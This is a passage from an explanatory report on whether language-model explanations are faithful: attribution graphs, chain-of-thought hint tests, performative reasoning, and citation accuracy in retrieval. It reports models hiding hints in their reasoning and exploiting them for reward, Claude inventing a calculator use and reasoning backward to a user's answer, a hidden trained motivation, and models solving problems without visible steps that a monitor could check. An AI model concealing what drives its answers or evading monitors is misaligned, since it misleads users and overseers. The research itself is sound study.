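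Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in the chat version of an earlier Gemma model, that was more closely related to wrong answers. It was active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that if one picks a wrong answer and a right one at random, the feature is more active for the wrong one 73% of the time.

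### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they show what the method can find but not what it would find in a wrong answer picked at random. If the mechanisms easiest to trace are also unusually simple, these cases may make models look more orderly than they are.

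The graph also describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder. The error terms are defined to close this gap for the prompt under study, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work alike, and nobody can interpret the error terms.

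Lange and colleagues, in a 2026 post that *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites, argue that training favors cross-layer transcoders that learn unfaithful circuits. This is plausible because training penalizes active features. A transcoder that goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" uses fewer features than one that goes through "Texas", even if the original model goes through "Texas". This is why interventions in the original model are so important, and why Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in its output.

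Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information the model moved from one word to another, but not why. If a model misreads a contract because it looked at the wrong date, the graph may not show why it looked there.

The method is also slow. When it works, a trained person usually understands a graph within one to two hours, and testing the result takes longer. If a model gave 10,000 wrong answers in a million, studying one graph for each would take a person 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or five to ten working years, and most of the graphs might reveal little. Anthropic also found that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, whereas modern models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

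These limits matter most when an investigation finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues think that failing to find a problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because their method could easily miss one. Similarly, when a model gives a false answer, a graph without a "known answer" feature doesn't prove that familiarity didn't contribute to the answer.

### New methods in 2026

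Researchers have sped up some of the manual work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a language model that labels and groups the features in a graph. Its evaluation covers one model and 15 reference graphs, and the method doesn't use each feature's location or its influence on other features. The task isn't yet automatic, as human experts still worked out the final circuit in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

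The most readable results come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy of the model translates an activation into ordinary text, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, on the assumption that a good description should contain enough information to recover what it describes.

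This method has already helped fix a fault in a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the translated activations helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. This is how interpretability researchers intend explanations to improve reliability, although the fault was not a false answer. In a separate test, auditors had to discover a hidden motivation that Anthropic had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it.

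The translations can be hallucinated too. One included the false statement that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A researcher can catch that mistake by reading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement is true, since a translation could be right about the main theme and wrong about a detail. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The translation method also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation would take too much computation.

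Other researchers question whether learned features are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and older model designs. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds neurons predictable and easy to describe concisely. If they are right, researchers can study the model itself without worrying whether a replacement is faithful. But Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

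Better features wouldn't make a model as readable as a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfect features would have to share the limited space of the residual stream. As a result, a model can have strong connections between features that never interact in practice, and someone reading only the connections could mistake these for part of the mechanism.

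Partly for such practical reasons, two leading teams now put less emphasis on explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now spends more time monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey still thinks that looking inside models is becoming more important, because newer ones can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

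### An explanation for a user or a court

A doctor might be able to compare an account of this kind with their own reasoning and notice if the model had ignored an important symptom. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph indicated that the pregnancy and, to a lesser degree, the blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

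In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses. They also warn against trusting medical answers without an expert.

Ordinary users would need a much simpler account. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents an interface in which a language model writes short labels for the features in a graph. One label, "identifying JSON syntax", refers to a data format and would mean little to most people. A sentence such as "the model recognised this name but may not have had the title" would be more useful, because the user would then know to look the title up. But the software would have to produce that sentence reliably and in seconds. A user who knows the title is doubtful also doesn't need to know about the features behind it.

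A court would have different needs. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice required an understandable account of the procedure actually applied to a person's data. Most people can't understand a graph with hundreds of nodes, and the graph describes a replacement model rather than the system that made the decision. An expert witness could instead testify that the original model stopped giving the false answer when researchers suppressed certain features. This resembles the test lawyers use for causation, which is whether the harm would have happened but for the fault. The opposing expert could reply that the suppression was far stronger than anything that happens naturally and that suppressing other features might have had the same effect.

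The claimant would also need access to the model. *circuit-tracer*, a free tool on PyPI, computes attribution graphs and lets users test them, but it requires the model's internal numbers, so Holmen couldn't have used it on ChatGPT. He would have had to rely on OpenAI or get a court order, and OpenAI would have had to keep the version of the model that produced the story.

For a rejected job or loan applicant, rerunning the application with one fact changed is usually easier than examining the model's internal workings, and it tests the real system. Evidence from those workings might matter more in a dispute about what a provider knew. If engineers had traced invented citations to a signal that responds to familiar names, and the company had released the model without trying to fix the problem, it would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen another invented citation.

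## Do a model's stated reasons describe how it reached its answer?

A model's own account is the only explanation most users and deployers can get, since anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer but few employers or loan applicants could trace a graph through a commercial model. Many researchers rely on such accounts too. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, the share was 38%.

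A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Because the model generates each token from all the text so far, this reasoning can influence the answer, while an explanation written afterwards can't. But the reasoning may still leave out whatever decided the answer, or the answer may have been fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

### How researchers test faithfulness

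The true cause of an answer is usually unknown, so researchers can't simply compare it with the stated reason. They use indirect tests instead.

| Test | What researchers do | Sign of an unfaithful account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add a clue that changes the answer | The model doesn't mention the clue | Covers only the planted cause |
| Edited reasoning | Cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake | The answer stays the same | A model that already knows the answer can fail |
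| Prediction | Use the explanation to predict answers to altered prompts | The predictions are wrong | Someone may predict well without the explanation |
| Internal evidence | Compare the text with the activations | The activations point to another method | Current tools miss much of the computation |

The most common test is the hint test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The example below uses the paper's steps and hint with an invented question.

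1. The researcher asks which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars. The options are A, nitrogen; B, carbon dioxide; C, argon; and D, oxygen. The model answers B, which is right.
2. The researcher picks a wrong option at random, in this case C, and asks again, adding that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is C.
3. The model now answers C. Since it switched to the option in the hint, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it. If it had stayed with B or moved to D, the trial would not count.
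4. Another language model reads the chain of thought. Suppose the text argues that argon is heavy, so Mars held on to it while lighter gases escaped, and never mentions the professor. The researcher counts this as unfaithful. If the text had said that the professor was probably right, it would have been faithful, though the answer would have been just as wrong.

The result is a rate:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning admits the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

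If the hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the model admits it in 21 of them, the rate is 70%. An admission is useful because readers who know that the answer came from a professor's opinion know what to check, while the story about heavy argon would lead them to check the wrong thing.

### The early tests

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an authority's opinion. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their chains of thought didn't mention the bias. The critical essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the question therefore can't shape the answer only through the stated reasoning, because the bias must have reached the answer by some other route.

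Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself that year, cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. The effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. They also compared models of different sizes from one family. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, the model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger ones did. The larger models may have already known more of the answers. If so, this test partly measures how much a model needs its reasoning rather than whether the reasoning is true.

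### Anthropic's 2025 study

The best-known hint study is *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

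The researchers used six kinds of hint. Two put social pressure on the model by citing an expert's opinion or claiming that the model had given the same answer before. Three indicated an answer through a visual pattern, data attached to the question or grading code. The sixth presented an answer as having been obtained without authorisation.

Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for rewards, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

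These figures are a reason not to assume that a hint had no effect just because the model didn't mention it. They don't show that three quarters of Claude's everyday explanations were false, since users rarely include an answer in their questions.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A hint test can show that a model left something out of its stated reasons. To learn how the model reached its answer, researchers have to examine its internal computation, as Anthropic's team did when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

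The activations indicated two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum and put it near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. When the researchers interfered with the last-digit features in a related example, the model's prediction changed as expected, so these features helped produce the prediction.

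When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had used the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. According to Anthropic, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic without writing anything down. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* also describes a model that adds by solving several smaller problems in parallel.

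This false account is harmless to someone checking the sum, because the schoolbook method gives the same result, but an engineer fixing an addition error might look for a carrying step that doesn't exist.

Anthropic found a worse case in a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards from it. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude reported a cosine of 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the reported cosine to match. But when the problem required the square root of 0.64, which Claude could work out, its written steps matched its activations and a wrong suggestion didn't change the result. A user who includes their own answer in a hard question may therefore get a derivation that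 seems to confirm it.

### Whether newer models are more faithful

Young repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' stated reasons included the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

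DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in Anthropic's study, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Young's hints were more explicit, his definition of an admission was broader, and the provider may have updated the model in between. Comparisons within Young's study are fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B. This is some evidence of progress, but it comes from only two pairs of models, none of them leading closed models.

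Users also may not read the text where the progress appears. Young searched the reasoning and then the final answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor".

| Model | Admits relying on the hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentions it in the reasoning | Mentions it in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
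| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

On average, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their answers. The newer DeepSeek model's answers are much less informative than R1's.

The table also shows that the results depend heavily on how an admission is defined. Qwen3.5-27B almost always mentioned the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 often classified the reasoning as not openly relying on it. For example, a chain of thought could include the professor's opinion and a statement that it will be ignored, followed by arguments for the professor's answer. A keyword search would count that as an admission, but a careful reader would not.

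Models were least open about social pressure. They admitted relying on an answer they had supposedly given earlier in 35.5% of cases and on an expert's opinion in 53.9%, compared with 79.4% for answers obtained without authorisation. This is a problem for reliability because ordinary users often mention their own and other people's opinions, but seldom supply answers obtained without authorisation.

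### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can mention every relevant fact and still mislead, because it may present a settled answer as an open question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each model at various points in its reasoning and tried to predict its final answer, using a probe on the activations and a separate language model, the monitor, that saw only the text. The researchers also forced the model to answer immediately.

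On MMLU questions, many of which require only recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before the monitor could. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

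They measured this by comparing how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference near 0 means that the answer became detectable from the text at about the same pace as from the activations.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond, the harder science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, but the forced answers support the same conclusion. They were also accurate early for MMLU questions and improved only gradually for the science questions, where the models seem to have needed the written steps.

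Changes of mind in the text were more informative. In answers where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of its steps, compared with 4.5% of steps in its other answers. A reader can treat a reversal as modest evidence that the model was uncertain. But a long, careful written discussion of a fact is weak evidence that the model deliberated, and many of the hallucinations that trouble users, such as wrong birthdays and dissertation titles, concern facts that a model either recalls or doesn't.

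### Explanations that predict behaviour

A correct explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that applies this test to mistakes models make in real conversations.

Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number from 0 up to 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so with the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, typically giving 2 to 9. One possible explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. This test could easily have counted against the explanation but instead supported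 it, and a programmer could use the explanation to avoid the error.

This approach also exposes a weakness of hint tests. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts's method for making models' explanations more faithful, which raised scores by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on hint tests without making its everyday explanations much more faithful.

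Reading the activations didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a third tool for reading activations didn't improve its predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but their output almost never indicated that one caused the other. The researchers didn't let the agent alter the activations, so the result doesn't count against experiments that do alter them, like the one on addition.

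Training was more promising. Models trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers got better at it, including on kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on. Training them to write full explanations had mixed results.

### When a model needs its written steps

The hints in most of these studies are very easy to use. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. The evaluation group METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that this makes chains of thought look less informative than they are. Multiple-choice questions add another problem, because a model may reach the hinted answer by guessing.

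METR therefore used mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the models had failed ten times out of ten, and it made many of the clues hard to decipher. One clue was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. The sentence has 54 characters, including spaces, so the answer is 4,056. A model that can't calculate this internally has to write out some of the work.

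Across 21,272 runs in which the models couldn't use the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps. It used a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which the model must either state that it used the clue or show every major step. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model that writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23, is faithful under this definition despite the false story about the dream, because a reader can check the whole calculation. Under a stricter definition that requires mentioning the clue, the models were unreliable even when the clue was complex.

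Unfaithful text could also be informative. A language model that saw the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. False alarms would still be a problem if clue use were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one in five flagged runs would have used a clue.

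*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other researchers who also found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The findings in *Reasoning Theater* are consistent with this. So a chain of thought deserves more trust on a hard calculation than on a question of recall.

But what counts as hard changes as models improve. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models the institute had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. The institute's own *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. METR's near-perfect result is therefore good evidence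 about problems that a model can't solve without writing out steps, but there are now fewer such problems.

### Useful reasons that may not be faithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests can settle how faithful self-explanations are. A model can answer the same prompt differently on two attempts, and removing a comma can change its answer. A model may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the prompt, so deleting a supposedly important word may have no effect. Altered prompts can look unnatural and trigger behaviour that wouldn't otherwise occur.

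These objections are strongest against tests that run each prompt once. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times, and chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 26 errors to 1. The objections are still a good reason to distrust small differences between models' faithfulness rates.

Herrewijnen and her co-authors propose that self-explanations also be judged by what they enable people to do. A model could put the output of a more faithful but technical method into plain language, with a separate check that the wording adds no causes. It could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Or several models could present arguments for different positions before a group decides. Researchers would measure whether people made better decisions with the explanations than without them.

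This standard is sensible for arguments the reader can check, such as a claim about a patient's blood pressure that the doctor can compare with the chart. But the position paper that proposes it reports no experiment, and people often find a model's reasons persuasive even when its answer is wrong. Separate tests are needed to find out whether such explanations help people catch errors.

### When the law asks for the logic actually applied

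A person contesting a decision needs to know what influenced it, even if the stated reason is a good one. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen applicants, and one applicant's file contains a note that the company rejected her last year. The model rejects her again and writes that she lacks management experience. This is true, so she accepts the explanation. But the model might have invited her to an interview if the note hadn't been there, and models were especially unlikely to mention being influenced by an earlier answer attributed to them. If the note was about someone else with the same name, she would not learn of the mistake from the explanation.

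Where EU law entitles the applicant to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, the model's paragraph may satisfy her without meeting that standard. An employer that only forwards the paragraph doesn't know whether it has told her the real reason. The employer would learn more by rerunning the application with and without the note. Karvonen and colleagues' system runs 5 to 15 experiments of this kind for each behaviour it investigates, at a cost of roughly $1 to $2, so expense is not a good reason to skip the test.

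## Do models answer more accurately when they must reason or cite sources?

An employer's model might judge an applicant more accurately if it writes out its reasons first, even if the reasons are incomplete and nobody reads them. The text a model has already written affects what it writes next, so writing an explanation can change the answer. Searching for sources or having a second model check the reasoning might also improve the answer.

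### Why written steps help with mathematics

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put a few worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and large models then wrote their own steps. On grade-school word problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM from 18% to 57%. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without such examples.

The steps help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. If it has $L$ layers and writes $n$ tokens of reasoning before the answer, an intermediate result can pass through up to

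$$(n+1)L$$

layers in sequence, because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. With 60 layers and 200 tokens, that is 12,060 layers instead of 60. To calculate 36 × 27 + 158, the model can write down 972 and then add 158 to it, instead of working out everything before the first digit of the answer. Logic puzzles and programming benefit in the same way, since each step depends on earlier ones.

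A model can also reuse a written mistake in later steps. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to calculate the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33. It wrote 29 instead of 1, got three more remainders wrong and used the wrong values in later multiplications. The final answer matched the written steps, so checking whether they were consistent would not have revealed the errors.

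### Reasoning about facts the model already knows

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models recall simple facts, even though a fact such as a birthday can't be worked out step by step. They tested two Gemini models and Qwen3-32B. Reasoning can be turned on or off in all three, so the answers with and without it came from the same stored knowledge.

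To find out why, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. The table gives the model's accuracy on two sets of short factual questions. The last row comes from a simulation that keeps only attempts in which the model recalled facts and got all of them right.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt per question | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
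|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning with only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The filler contains no information but gives the model more tokens over which to compute. Without reasoning, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With ordinary reasoning or long filler, it gave the right year, 2018, but a single "Let me think." wasn't enough. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse again.

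The content of the reasoning can help too. The model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal until it had listed the first nine. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to related facts like these, whereas in the table filler accounts for most of it. The difference probably comes from the measure, because they mainly looked at whether at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. If each attempt has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

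$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

This matters to a developer, who can train the model to favor the rare successes, but a user normally gets one attempt.

The recalled facts can also be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of attempts with only correct facts in the reasoning led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. A gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. However, they observed the false facts rather than inserting them, so low confidence could have caused both the false facts and the wrong answers, as Yu and colleagues point out.

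### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Several studies in 2025 found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on factual questions, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this finding as consistent. It still holds for some comparisons between models in 2026, including those in *PhantomBench* (2026). But more reasoning did not raise the hallucination rate in *PhantomBench*, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

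The difference in accuracy nearly disappears when the same recent model answers with and without reasoning. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a reference world whose facts the researchers control. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% without reasoning and 4.8% to 5.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% without reasoning and 7.7% to 8.1% with it. Most of Claude's increase came from questions about causes, where the rate rose from 19.7% to between 24.0% and 27.1%.

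Differences in training are a likely reason for the larger gaps between models. In a comparison of 12 pairs of systems cited by Yu and colleagues, all four reasoning models trained first on worked demonstrations and then with rewards did better than their counterparts on two factual tests. The three trained with rewards alone did worse on one of the tests. Across the 58 sources in their survey, Yu and colleagues found no proof that any specific change improved reasoning while making factual answers less reliable under matched conditions. They note that the question remains open because few studies used a design that could settle it.

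Reasoning can also change how readily a model answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that when gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new hallucinations were on questions it had previously declined. Longer reasoning had the opposite effect on Grok-3 mini, which declined to answer in 93.1% of the cases where a hallucination disappeared. Differences in how readily models answer help explain why o4-mini made so many more errors on SimpleQA than gpt-5-thinking-mini.

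Reasoning can make individual answers worse even when it helps on average. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one after reasoning. Further reasoning gives a model no new evidence about an uncertain fact, but more chances to confuse two people with similar names. For recent models, the 2025 findings are a weak reason to turn reasoning off, but they do justify checking how often a particular model declines to answer.

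### Reasons written after the answer

Reasons written after the answer can't bring these benefits, unless the model contradicts its answer while writing them and then corrects it. It is therefore better to ask for the explanation first and the answer last than to ask for "yes or no, then explain".

Many chatbots now reason before answering, often without showing the reasoning to the user, and then write a separate justification with the answer. The earlier reasoning may have improved the answer, but the justification could not have, because the chatbot wrote it after the answer.

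### How retrieval works

Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to solve this by giving the model documents to read.

1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine finds passages on the web or in a private database, by matching words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning.
3. The system ranks the passages and puts the best ones into the prompt with the question.
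4. The model writes an answer using the passages and whatever it learned in training.
5. The model or other software attaches links to individual statements.

The model can ignore the passages in step 4, and the link in step 5 may lead to a page that didn't supply the statement. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of such a model in 2026. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), they found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

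### Whether the cited page exists

Asking a model for references without giving it a search tool is risky. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 references that four models produced from memory. At most 47.5% of any model's references existed. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) found that models didn't give references unless asked, so asking for them can add errors that the answer wouldn't otherwise contain. Agreement between models was useful for filtering out invented references, since 95.6% of works that at least three models cited were real.

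References are much more likely to exist when the system can search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses from ten such systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed.

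In a second test, with three models, the share of dead links of any kind ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In healthcare and medicine, the share was 5.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.1% with GPT-5.1 and 17.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers gave the models a tool that checks links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three.

Audits of this kind can be wrong, because a failed search doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers couldn't be traced to any existing work.

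### Real links and an unsupported claim

A parent asks Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumps their head. Above the search results is an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's Gemini model, which tells her to keep the child awake and cites web pages for this. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Does the Citation Matter?*

The cited pages load, so a link checker would find nothing wrong, but none of them contains the advice to keep the child awake. The unsupported claim could still be true, so the parent would have to look elsewhere to learn whether the advice is right.

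In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) tested AI agents on biomedical research questions and found that only 0.7% of 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% didn't support the claim, or 10.6% when a different model judged them. In one case, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective, which was roughly true, but the real article it cited was an eye study that never mentioned vaccines. Since most of the bad citations led to real papers, a working link is weak evidence in this field that a source supports the claim.

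In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split overviews on trending searches into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages.

| Topic | Claims that the cited pages supported |
|---|---|
| Health | 94.8% |
| Politics | 93.7% |
| Science | 91.8% |
| Business and finance | 91.4% |
| Technology | 89.4% |
| Jobs and education | 87.7% |
| Shopping | 85.9% |
| All topics | 89.0% |

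The figures for technology, jobs and education, and shopping leave out searches for rapidly changing information, such as school closures, because the pages may have changed before the researchers saved them. Most unsupported claims were additions that no cited page mentioned, such as a statement that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the site AXS. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims. The researchers didn't read social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

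Agnoli and colleagues also studied AI Overviews in 2026, but they estimate that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements about health, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between this figure and the 94.8% from Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions from a medical benchmark, many of them long and complicated. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page cited in the overview, even if the link was attached to another sentence. Their figure is therefore a better guide to how often the evidence is on any of the cited pages, while the 56.7% is a better guide to how often a reader will find it by following the link beside a statement.

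### Whether answers with better citations are more accurate

Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written. Overviews whose statements matched their sources were no more accurate or complete than the rest. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. Among overviews for which physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made at least one such claim.

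One possible explanation is that Gemini writes the answer from memory and the system then looks for matching pages. In that case the citations, like reasons written after an answer, couldn't have improved it. Agnoli and colleagues also suggest that the sources may be outdated or disagree with medical consensus. They couldn't test these explanations because they didn't compare Gemini with and without search. The overviews without citations also tended to answer longer and riskier questions, so they aren't directly comparable to the overviews with citations.

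The evidence on AI Overviews undermines the assumption that an answer is more accurate because it has citations, but it doesn't show that retrieval is useless. Models can be accurate when they are given a document and a narrow question about it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy.

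### Asking another model to check the reasoning

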